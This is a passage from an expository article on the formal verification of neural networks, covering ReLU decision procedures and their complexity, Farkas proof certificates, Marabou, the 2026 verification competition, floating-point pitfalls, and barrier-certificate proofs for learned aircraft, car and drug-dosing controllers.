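Once we choose a case for every unit, the whole problem is a system of linear equations and inequalities. Standard methods, such as the simplex algorithm, can tell whether such a system has a solution. If any choice of cases gives a system with a solution, that solution is a violation. If no choice does, the network is safe. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ choices, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so nobody could try them all. But there are finitely many, so this is a decision procedure. It works for any ReLU network with rational weights, provided that linear inequalities describe both the region and the bad outputs. (Smooth units, such as sigmoids, don't split into linear cases.)

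A ReLU network performs the same number of operations on every input and then stops, whereas a Turing machine can run for any number of steps. The network has infinitely many possible inputs, but they fall into finitely many regions, and on each region the network computes a single linear function.

Verifiers try to avoid most case splits. The bounds on the inputs imply bounds on every weighted sum. If a sum cannot be negative anywhere in the region, its unit is always active and needs no split. Reluplex extended the simplex algorithm to handle ReLUs and split on a unit only when necessary. This let it verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Even so, some ACAS Xu questions took days and others didn't finish, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

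### Finding a violation is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For a ReLU network, the evidence can be a list of which units are active, since checking it requires solving only one linear system. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

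A translation from 3-SAT shows this. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true. A clause looks like "p or q or not r". The 2026 competition includes test networks that Edoardo Manino built from random 3-SAT problems. A problem with v variables and c clauses gives a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. One construction with those dimensions works as follows.

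Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause "p or q or not r", a unit computes ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)). When all inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these units, so for such inputs y₁ equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

The inputs might be fractions, and p = q = 0.5 would satisfy the unit even though neither is true. To exclude fractions, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The output y₂ is the sum of these terms. The 3-SAT problem therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A fast method for finding violations in ReLU networks would therefore give a fast method for solving 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

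Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most experts believe none exists. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

### A worked certificate

A network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). We want to prove that y is always less than 1.1. To do so, we assume that y is at least 1.1 for some x and derive a contradiction in each of two cases.

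If x ≥ 0, the unit ReLU(x) is active and ReLU(−x) is inactive, so y = x. A violation would have to satisfy

x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1.1,

where the second inequality is another way of writing x ≥ 1.1. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false, so this case contains no violation.

The proof used each of these inequalities once, so their multipliers are 1 and 1. The remaining constraints, −x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 1, have multiplier 0. This list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. In general, we write each constraint as "linear expression ≤ constant", and a Farkas certificate gives each constraint a multiplier such that

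- no multiplier is negative;
- after multiplying and adding, all the variables cancel;
- the constants add up to a negative number.

By Farkas's lemma, a system of linear inequalities has such a certificate whenever it has no solution. If the constraints contain only rational numbers, the multipliers can be rational too, so a checker can test them in exact arithmetic. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, adds that a system with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The example has one variable and uses two.

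If x ≤ 0, then y = −x, and a violation would have to satisfy −x ≤ 1 and x ≤ −1.1. Adding these again gives 0 ≤ −0.1. The complete proof is a tree with one split and two leaves:

| Part of the tree | Constraints | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Root | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.1 | split on the sign of x |
| Leaf for x ≥ 0 | x ≤ 1, −x ≤ −1.1 | multipliers 1 and 1 |
| Leaf for x ≤ 0 | −x ≤ 1, x ≤ −1.1 | multipliers 1 and 1 |

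A checker must confirm that the constraints at each leaf match the network, that the multipliers work, and that the cases cover every input. Gokavarapu (2025) shows in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* that ruling out a violation in every branch of a split then rules it out for the node above. Repeating this up the tree proves the claim at the root.

A good verifier would prove this example without splitting. Between s = −1 and s = 1, the graph of ReLU(s) never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so ReLU(s) ≤ (s + 1)/2. Applying this bound to both units gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.1. The bound is not exact, since at s = 0 it equals 1/2 while the unit outputs 0. If the bound is too loose to give a contradiction, the verifier splits.

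### The solver need not be trusted

The decision procedure's answers are only as reliable as the program that implements it. A certificate removes the need to trust that program, as it does in proof-carrying code.

Ladner and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its author blames partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

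Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the offending input. A false claim of safety is harder to catch because the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they discover the error only if another tool produces a counterexample. For this reason, some of the tests have known answers or contain deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect. If it also produced certificates, its users wouldn't need to know who or what wrote the code. The competition doesn't yet require certificates of safety, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

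### How long a certificate can be

Every safe ReLU network has a certificate. In the worst case, the tree splits on all N units and has 2ᴺ leaves, each with a Farkas certificate. The length of the shortest proof therefore has a computable limit, as in any decidable theory, but no search could reach that limit for ACAS Xu.

Some safe networks do need enormous trees. The following example adapts one Robert Jeroslow published in 1974 about a different kind of problem. A network has 101 inputs between 0 and 1, and two outputs. The first output is the sum of the inputs. The second is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over every input x, so it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. The claim is that the first output is never 50.5 when the second is 0. This is obviously true, because a sum of 0s and 1s is a whole number.

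A tree that splits only on ReLUs needs at least 2⁵⁰ leaves, or about 10¹⁵, to prove it. Each useful split fixes one input at 0 or 1, so after 49 splits at least 52 inputs are not fixed. The straight-line bounds still allow these inputs to be fractions, so the sum can be exactly 50.5 whichever way the others were fixed. The linear constraints therefore still have a solution, and every branch needs at least 50 splits.

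A proof system that could use the fact about whole numbers would need only a few lines. But no proof system can have short certificates for all safe ReLU networks unless NP = coNP. A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is this network safe?" is in coNP because a violation is evidence for "no", and it is coNP-complete because the opposite question, "Does this network have a violation?", is NP-complete.

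If every safe network had a certificate, in any format, whose length and checking time were polynomial in the size of the network, then NP would equal coNP. A 3-SAT problem with no solution translates into a safe network, and that network's certificate would be short evidence that the 3-SAT problem has no solution. Every problem in coNP translates into showing that a 3-SAT problem has no solution, so every problem in coNP would also be in NP. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

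The length of a certificate also depends on how the network is written. The competition benchmark Relusplitter replaces a network with one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It turns units that are always active or always inactive into units that can be either, which gives the verifier more cases to consider.

### Certificates from Marabou

Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, can produce certificates of this kind. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the program builds the proof tree while it searches, adding a node at each case split and a list of multipliers whenever it rules out a branch. It also records lemmas, which are tighter bounds derived during the search, and each lemma needs its own proof. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is at most 5.

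Marabou simplifies the problem before it starts recording the proof, so that step remains in the trusted base, and some of its features don't work when it produces proofs. It also uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so a list of multipliers may fail to give the contradiction it should. In the first tests, reported in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), checking failed for 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors.

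Marabou's original checker, written in C++, used floating-point arithmetic too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and used Imandra to prove the version of Farkas's lemma that the checker relies on. They also proved some facts about how the program handles case splits, but have not yet proved the whole program correct. The new checker is slower than the original.

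*PICID* (2025) describes another approach, which translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a standard format that other checkers can read. Marabou tests each list of multipliers before recording it. If a list fails, Marabou marks that branch for an external solver that is less prone to rounding errors. That solver may supply a correct proof or show that Marabou made a mistake.

The proofs for the ACAS Xu networks contained on average about 302,000 lists of multipliers, most of which turned out to be unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to remove unnecessary lemmas. The first is to trace which lemmas the contradiction at each leaf used, directly or indirectly, so that Marabou can delete the rest. The second is to find lemmas that a contradiction used but doesn't need. For instance, if the constants add up to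 −2 and dropping a lemma would raise the total to −1, the contradiction still holds without that lemma.

The table gives averages before and after both steps, for the safe networks that every version of the program could handle:

| Networks | Lists of multipliers | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
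| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 |
| Wine types | 55,343 → 34,852 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Sentences | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 |

Checking a certificate is simpler than finding one, but it isn't always faster. For the digit classifier, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it (1,633 seconds versus 1,278). For Necula and Lee's packet filters, checking was thousands of times faster than proving.

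Shorter proofs also let the program answer more questions. The original version answered 123 of 180 ACAS Xu questions and ran out of memory on the other 57. Tracing which lemmas were needed, without the second step, raised the number answered to 151. The remaining 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose shortening proofs further by verifying a smaller network. They build it by merging units that behave similarly and replacing the units' exact contribution with a range of possible values. The certificate has two parts, a proof that the smaller network is safe and a proof that its range of outputs always includes the original network's output. Elboher and colleagues haven't yet tested how much this shortens proofs.

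To prove something about a whole aircraft or robot, engineers need to combine a result about its network with a proof about the rest of the system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a tool that carries such results into several proof assistants. Vehicle doesn't yet import the verifier's certificate, so the larger proof still depends on the verifier being right. Its developers expect to add certificate import.

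### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

The networks in the 2026 competition range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier, and the questions about it are whether changing anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 can alter its answer. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving safety in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. Only 18 of the questions concern VGG16.

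The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If only one pixel changes, many units may stay active or inactive, so the verifier has few cases to consider. A much smaller network can be harder to verify if many of its units can switch. Konstantin Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify, with up to 1,000 seconds for each question. It left 2,994 questions (5%) unanswered overall, and 14% for one of the classifiers. The decision procedure would eventually answer all of them.

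Networks with certificates are much smaller. Isac and colleagues used every competition benchmark that Marabou could reasonably handle while producing proofs. The largest of those networks, the digit classifier, has about 575,000 parameters.

### Real numbers and floating-point execution

Even a perfect certificate of this kind is a proof about a network that computes with real numbers. But computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, rounding after almost every operation. The result can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and software.

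A small change to the worked example shows what can go wrong. Let

y = 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000,

with x between −1 and 1 as before. In real arithmetic, y = x when x ≥ 0 and y = −x when x ≤ 0, so this is the same function as before and the same certificate proves that y never reaches 1.1. But the 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. When x = −1, the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000. If it subtracts 100,000,000 next and then adds 2·ReLU(1), it gets y = 2, which violates the property. If it adds the 2 first, it loses that in rounding too and gets y = 0. The correct value is 1.

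These weights are contrived, but ordinary networks have the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took a trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust for certain images, and found inputs that violated this robustness when the network ran in floating-point arithmetic. They also designed networks whose weights made another verifier give wrong results. Someone who supplies both a network and a proof of its safety could use the same trick.

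The competition's organisers have encountered the problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so one tool could prove a network safe while another submitted an acceptable counterexample. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that answered "safe", so both answers can still earn full points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for such borderline cases no standard of correctness holds for every way of running the network.

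Exact checkers such as Desmartin's catch the verifier's rounding errors but not the network's own, because they confirm a statement about the ideal network. Isac and colleagues write that modelling a particular implementation is still an open challenge for the field.

One fix is to calculate how large the rounding errors can be and prove the property with at least that much margin. In the original worked example, y is at most 1, which leaves a margin of 0.1, ample for such a small calculation. In the modified version, a single rounding near 100 million can cause an error of up to 4, so it would correctly fail this test. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, is designed to allow for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

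Another repair is to verify the floating-point program itself, including every rounding. This is also decidable, because five 32-bit inputs have only 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations. But rounding breaks up the large linear regions that make ReLU networks manageable, so proofs become much harder to find. A proof would also apply to only one order of operations, and changing the software library or processor could require a new one.

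## Learned controllers: certificates where no decision procedure is known

A verifier for ReLU networks checks properties of a single pass through a network. A controller runs its network repeatedly, and each output changes the physical state that supplies the next input. A network that steers a car could make small corrections that each look harmless, and the car could still swing more and more widely until it left the road. Proving that the car never leaves the road means proving that it stays on the road at every later moment, much as proving that a Turing machine never halts means ruling out halting at every later step. Unlike a Turing machine's state, though, the physical state consists of real numbers and usually changes continuously.

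Safety is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with the discrete steps of a program. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) notes that even the question of which states a system can reach is decidable only for very restricted classes. Engineers can still prove particular controllers safe by finding an invariant, which they usually write as an inequality.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

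Let x be the state of the system, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and let x′ be its rate of change. The equation x′ = f(x) describes the motion, where f combines the physics with the network's output. If B is a smooth function of the state, its rate of change along the motion is

B′(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x),

which multiplies each partial derivative of B by the rate of change of that coordinate and adds the results. Computing B′ doesn't require solving the equation of motion, which is fortunate because most such equations have no solution formula.

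A barrier certificate is a function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every bad state x;
- B′(x) < 0 for every state x with B(x) = 0.

Suppose the system went from a starting state to a bad one. B would have to become positive, so there would be a last moment before the bad state at which B was 0. The third property requires B to be falling at that moment, but it can't be, because it is positive immediately afterwards. So the system never reaches a bad state, and the states with B ≤ 0 form an invariant.

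A Lyapunov function proves that a system stays near a resting point, here taken to be 0. It is a function V with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and V′(x) ≤ 0. Since V never increases, a system that starts with V ≤ c keeps V ≤ c forever. If V′ is negative everywhere except at 0, the system also returns to 0 from any nearby state.

Both arguments assume that x′ = f(x) describes the system exactly, with perfect sensors, no disturbances and a controller that reacts continuously. To allow for wind, engineers can add a wind variable to f and require the third property to hold for every wind speed within a stated limit, though the proof then does not cover stronger winds.

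### A controller with one tanh unit

The function tanh is a smooth activation function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. Consider the system

x′ = −x + ½ tanh x.

The state x starts in the region |x| ≤ 1 and must never leave it. Without the controller, x would drift towards 0. The controller, a single tanh unit with output weight ½, pushes x away from 0.

Let V = x². Then

V′ = 2x · x′ = −2x² + x tanh x.

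The slope of tanh is at most 1, so |tanh x| ≤ |x| and x tanh x ≤ x². This gives V′ ≤ −x², so V never rises and |x| never exceeds 1. V is a Lyapunov function, and B = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate because B′ ≤ −1 wherever B = 0.

The bound on tanh also makes the proof easier for a computer to check. If u stands for the output of the tanh unit, the remaining claim is that for all real numbers x and u,

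if u² ≤ x², then −2x² + xu ≤ −x².

This sentence contains only addition, multiplication and order, with no tanh. It follows from the identity 2(x² − xu) = (x − u)² + (x² − u²), since neither term on the right is negative. A decision procedure could also have settled it without anyone finding the identity.

Replacing tanh with a bound can lose too much information to prove safety. If the output weight is 1.2 instead of ½, the same bound gives only V′ ≤ 0.4x², which doesn't show that V decreases. The system is still safe, because at x = 1 the rate of change is −1 + 1.2 tanh 1, or about −0.09, so the state moves inwards. A tighter bound, such as tanh 1 < 0.77, is enough to prove this.

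### Tarski's theorem

In work published in 1951, Alfred Tarski proved that the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is decidable. His procedure removes the quantifiers ("for every x", "there is an x") one at a time. For example, it can replace "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with the equivalent condition b² − 4c ≥ 0. A sentence with no quantifiers left contains only comparisons between particular numbers, so a program can evaluate it.

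The same language is undecidable for the whole numbers. But formulas about the reals cannot single out the whole numbers, because any condition they express on one real variable holds on a finite number of intervals and isolated points.

If polynomials describe the motion, the starting states and the bad states, Tarski's procedure can decide whether a proposed polynomial B has each of the three properties of a barrier certificate. This also works for a ReLU controller, because the language can express the two cases of each unit. Checking a proposed certificate therefore always ends. For any fixed degree, the procedure can even decide whether a polynomial certificate exists, by treating its coefficients as variables.

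However, the standard modern method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⱽ for V variables, according to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024). If every unit of a network has its own variable, even a small network has far too many variables for this method.

### Exponential activations

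Tarski also asked whether his result extends to the real numbers with the exponential function, exp(x) = eˣ, and the question is still open. It matters for networks because tanh and the sigmoid function, exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), are built from exponentials.

One difficulty is recognising zero. A program can calculate an expression such as exp(2) − 7 to any number of digits. If the value is not zero, enough digits will show whether it is positive or negative. But if it is exactly zero, every digit will be zero, and no finite number of them can rule out a nonzero digit later.

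Schanuel's conjecture would rule out unexplained coincidences of this kind. It concerns numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a sum of rational multiples of them is 0 only if every multiple is 0. It states that at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ) are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. For 1 and e, for example, it implies that no such equation connects e and exp(e). D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still assume it without proof in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

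Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, the theory of the reals with exponentiation is decidable. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof that uses a short list of axioms. The axioms describe an ordered field in which exp(0) = 1, exp is its own derivative, and every bounded, non-empty set that a formula can define has a least upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, these axioms prove or refute every sentence of the language, so a program can decide any sentence by listing theorems until the sentence or its negation appears.

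Anyone could write that program today. The axioms are true of the real numbers even if Schanuel's conjecture is false, so every answer the program gives is right. Only the guarantee that it always stops depends on the conjecture.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) links Tarski's question directly to neural networks. For networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units, where NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), verification is decidable exactly when the theory of the reals with exponentiation is decidable.

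Turning a network into a formula with exponentials is easy. For instance, y = sigmoid(x) becomes (exp(x) + 1) · y = exp(x). For the converse, the proof builds a logarithm out of the network's activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

where sigmoid⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so verification questions about these networks can express multiplication as well. This half of the proof needs NLReLU. Networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units might therefore be decidable even if exponentiation is not.

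These results concern a single pass through a network. A decision procedure for exponentiation could check a proposed barrier certificate for a tanh controller, but it would not decide whether the controller stays safe forever.

### Listing polynomials and checking each one

For a system described by polynomials, a program can search for a barrier certificate as follows:

1. Set n to 1.
2. List the polynomials of degree at most n whose coefficients are fractions with numerators and denominators no larger than n in size.
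3. Use Tarski's procedure to test whether each one is a barrier certificate. If one passes, print it and stop.
4. Add 1 to n and go back to step 2.

Each round is finite, and the program never certifies an unsafe system. Like the program that lists every proof, it is far too slow to use, but it would eventually find any polynomial certificate with rational coefficients. For a controller with tanh units, it can also list tighter and tighter polynomial bounds on tanh and treat each unit's output as an unknown number between them.

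The search is guaranteed to succeed only if a certificate exists. A theorem that derives the existence of a certificate from safety is called a converse theorem. Stefan Ratschan proved one showing that every robustly safe system of ordinary differential equations has a barrier certificate. A system is robustly safe if it stays safe after any sufficiently small change to its equations.

That certificate may not be a polynomial, but on a closed, bounded region, polynomials with rational coefficients can approximate any smooth function and its slopes arbitrarily closely. If a certificate satisfies the three conditions with a margin, a close enough polynomial satisfies them too. So the search succeeds for robustly safe systems on a bounded region, provided leaving the region counts as bad.

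The region has to be bounded. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstić and Pablo Parrilo showed in 2011 that the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y returns to 0 from every starting point but has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. Starting from x = y = k, it passes through the point x = exp(k − 1), y = 1 on its way back. A Lyapunov function has to be positive everywhere except at 0 and fall along every such path. No polynomial can do both, because the value of x at that point grows exponentially with k.

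### Borderline systems

In the tanh example, suppose the output weight is exactly 1/tanh 1, or about 1.313. At x = 1 the controller's outward push then cancels the inward drift, so a system that starts there stays there. The system is safe because no path can cross a resting point, but with any larger weight it could leave the region.

This system has no barrier certificate. B(1) ≤ 0 because 1 is a starting state, and B is positive just above 1 because every state there is bad, so B(1) must be 0. The third property then requires B′(1) < 0, but the state doesn't move at x = 1, so B′(1) = 0. The search would run forever, although a person can prove in one sentence that the system is safe.

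A program can also look for violations by simulating the system and tracking the largest possible error. If it runs this search alongside the search for certificates, one of the two will end whenever the system is robustly safe or robustly unsafe. In 2014 Ratschan proved a result of this kind for nonlinear hybrid systems and called their safety "quasi-decidable". For a borderline system, both searches may run forever.

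This doesn't contradict the undecidability of hybrid systems. The usual undecidability proofs use a physical system that simulates a Turing machine, for example by storing the tape in the digits of a real number. A tiny disturbance would corrupt the distant digits and ruin the computation, so these examples aren't robust.

The definition of "robust" matters, however. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) cites a proof that hybrid systems remain undecidable under another definition, which requires a system that accepts one run to accept all sufficiently similar runs. This definition does not require the system to tolerate any change in its equations.

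Recent work states such results in terms of formal proofs. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that proof search decides robust claims that a system stays safe up to a fixed time, and robust claims that it can reach a goal. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a proof system in which every true robust claim about reaching a goal has a proof, even if the hybrid system may run without a time limit and repeat its loop any number of times.

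### Delta-decidability

Another approach is to allow a small tolerance, δ. Gao, Avigad and Clarke developed this idea in *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) and its companion paper, *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012). It works for any function that a program can compute to arbitrary precision, including exp, sine and tanh, as long as the variables range over bounded intervals.

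Suppose that a violation is a state x with g(x) ≥ 0. A delta-complete procedure always stops with one of two answers:

- "No" means that no violation exists: g(x) < 0 for every x in the region.
- "Delta-yes" means that g(x) ≥ −δ for some x, so the system violates the condition or comes within δ of doing so.

If there is no violation but some state comes within δ of one, both answers are correct and the procedure may give either, which is why it can always stop. It can divide the region into small boxes and calculate bounds on g in each. It discards the boxes where g must be negative and splits the others until they are small enough to justify one of the answers.

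For example, suppose the output weight in the tanh system is 1.3. A violation at x = 1 would require −1 + 1.3 tanh 1 to be at least 0, but it is about −0.01. With δ = 0.1, the procedure may answer "delta-yes", which doesn't show that the system is unsafe. With δ = 0.001, it must answer "no", which proves that the state moves inwards at x = 1.

If we halve δ after every "delta-yes", the procedure will eventually confirm any condition that holds with a margin. It can therefore replace Tarski's procedure in the search for certificates when a controller has tanh units. For a borderline condition, it would return "delta-yes" forever.

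Isac and colleagues note that calculating a network's largest output is NP-complete even to within a given tolerance, for sigmoid units as well as ReLUs. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver based on delta-decidability that also produces proofs of its answers.

In *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and Chen (2014) apply the method directly to hybrid systems, without a barrier certificate. A "no" answer then rules out violations only during a bounded period, so covering all later times still requires an invariant.

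### Learned certificates

Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the barrier certificate. A solver looks for states where this network breaks one of the three conditions. The researchers add those states to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat until the solver proves that no such states exist.

The solver's final check has to cover the controller, the certificate and the physics together. Teuber and colleagues report that earlier methods for proving safety over unlimited time had not scaled beyond 30 units in comparable settings. Some researchers skip the check, but a learned certificate proves nothing without it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* still lists verifying such certificates as a possible use for its Vehicle tool, not something the tool already does.

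### Verifying an aircraft controller

Teuber and colleagues avoid learning a certificate by starting from a safety proof that people have already written. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. For a car that follows another, the safety claim has the form

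start → [(control; drive)\*] gap > 0,

where the star means "repeat any number of times". In each round the controller picks an acceleration, and the cars then move according to their equations for at most a fixed time.

The method has four steps:

1. Prove that a control envelope is safe, using an invariant. The envelope is a rule that says which actions are allowed in each state, and it usually allows several.
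2. Derive a formula that tests whether a given action obeys the envelope.
3. Use a network verifier to prove that the network never chooses a forbidden action in any state within the invariant.
4. Conclude that the system is safe for unlimited time with the network in control.

The theorem behind the last step covers most common activation functions, including sigmoids. It assumes that the envelope's proof is correct, that the verifier is sound and that the equations describe the physical system. Step 3 is decidable if the network is built from polynomial pieces, as ReLU networks are, but nobody knows whether it is decidable for sigmoids.

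The conditions in step 3 are rarely linear, even for a ReLU network. For example, a car approaching another at relative speed v with maximum braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop closing in, so any invariant must depend on v². The team's program replaces such curves with straight-line bounds and passes the resulting linear problems to a ReLU verifier. If the verifier finds a possible violation, the program locates the surrounding region in which the network is linear. It then checks the original condition exactly, with only the network's few inputs as variables, which limits the computation that real arithmetic requires.

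The main test used networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. These networks advise pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. Each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, or 270 in total, and chooses among nine advisories. The envelope came from an earlier proof by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues.

The analysis covered other aircraft in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the pilot's aircraft and 6 to 40 seconds from a near collision. The pilot's aircraft could climb or descend at up to 100 feet per second. Simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries for the verifier, but the team's program needed only about 19,000.

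| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
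| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one violation, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then advises a descent at that rate. This leads to a near collision six seconds later that a better advisory would have avoided. For the "do not climb" case, the straight-line bounds alone produced false alarms, and only the exact check proved safety.

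The two "safe" results apply only if the aircraft start within the invariant and the other aircraft stays level. They also leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. When the team allowed the other aircraft to climb or descend, they found violations in these two cases as well.

They also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

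### Proofs about a car and a drug dispenser

Teuber and colleagues used an argument on paper to combine the network verifier's result with the proof about the physical system. The Vehicle tool lets users combine them in a proof assistant. The user specifies a property of the network, and Vehicle passes it to a verifier such as Marabou. Vehicle then exports the property to the proof assistant as an assumption, and the user proves that any controller with this property keeps the whole system safe.

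One example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Time passes in steps, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step. At each step the car's sideways position changes by its own sideways speed plus the wind speed. A sensor measures the position with an error of at most 0.25, and the network adds a correction c to the car's sideways speed, based on the latest reading r₁ and the one before, r₀. The network must satisfy

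|c + 2r₁ − r₀| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

This linear condition is enough to keep the car within 3 units of the middle of the road. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three successive positions, and let s be the latest change in the wind. The car's next move equals its previous move plus c and s, so

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + s.

The condition on the network means that c = −2r₁ + r₀ + d for some d smaller than 1.25 in size. Each reading is the true position plus an error, so r₁ = p₁ + e₁ and r₀ = p₀ + e₀. Substituting these makes the positions cancel:

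p₂ = −2e₁ + e₀ + d + s.

The size of p₂ is therefore less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. If two successive positions are within 3 units of the middle, both readings are within 3.25, so the condition applies and the next position is within 3 units too. The car starts in the middle and moves at most 1 unit in the first step, so by induction it never leaves the road.

The Vehicle team proved this in the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Agda's standard library has no standard version of the real numbers, so Vehicle uses rational numbers there. This is sound only if the network contains no functions such as tanh.

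The team's second example is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit. After a single dose D, the standard equation for the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt)),

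where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration from one dose rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

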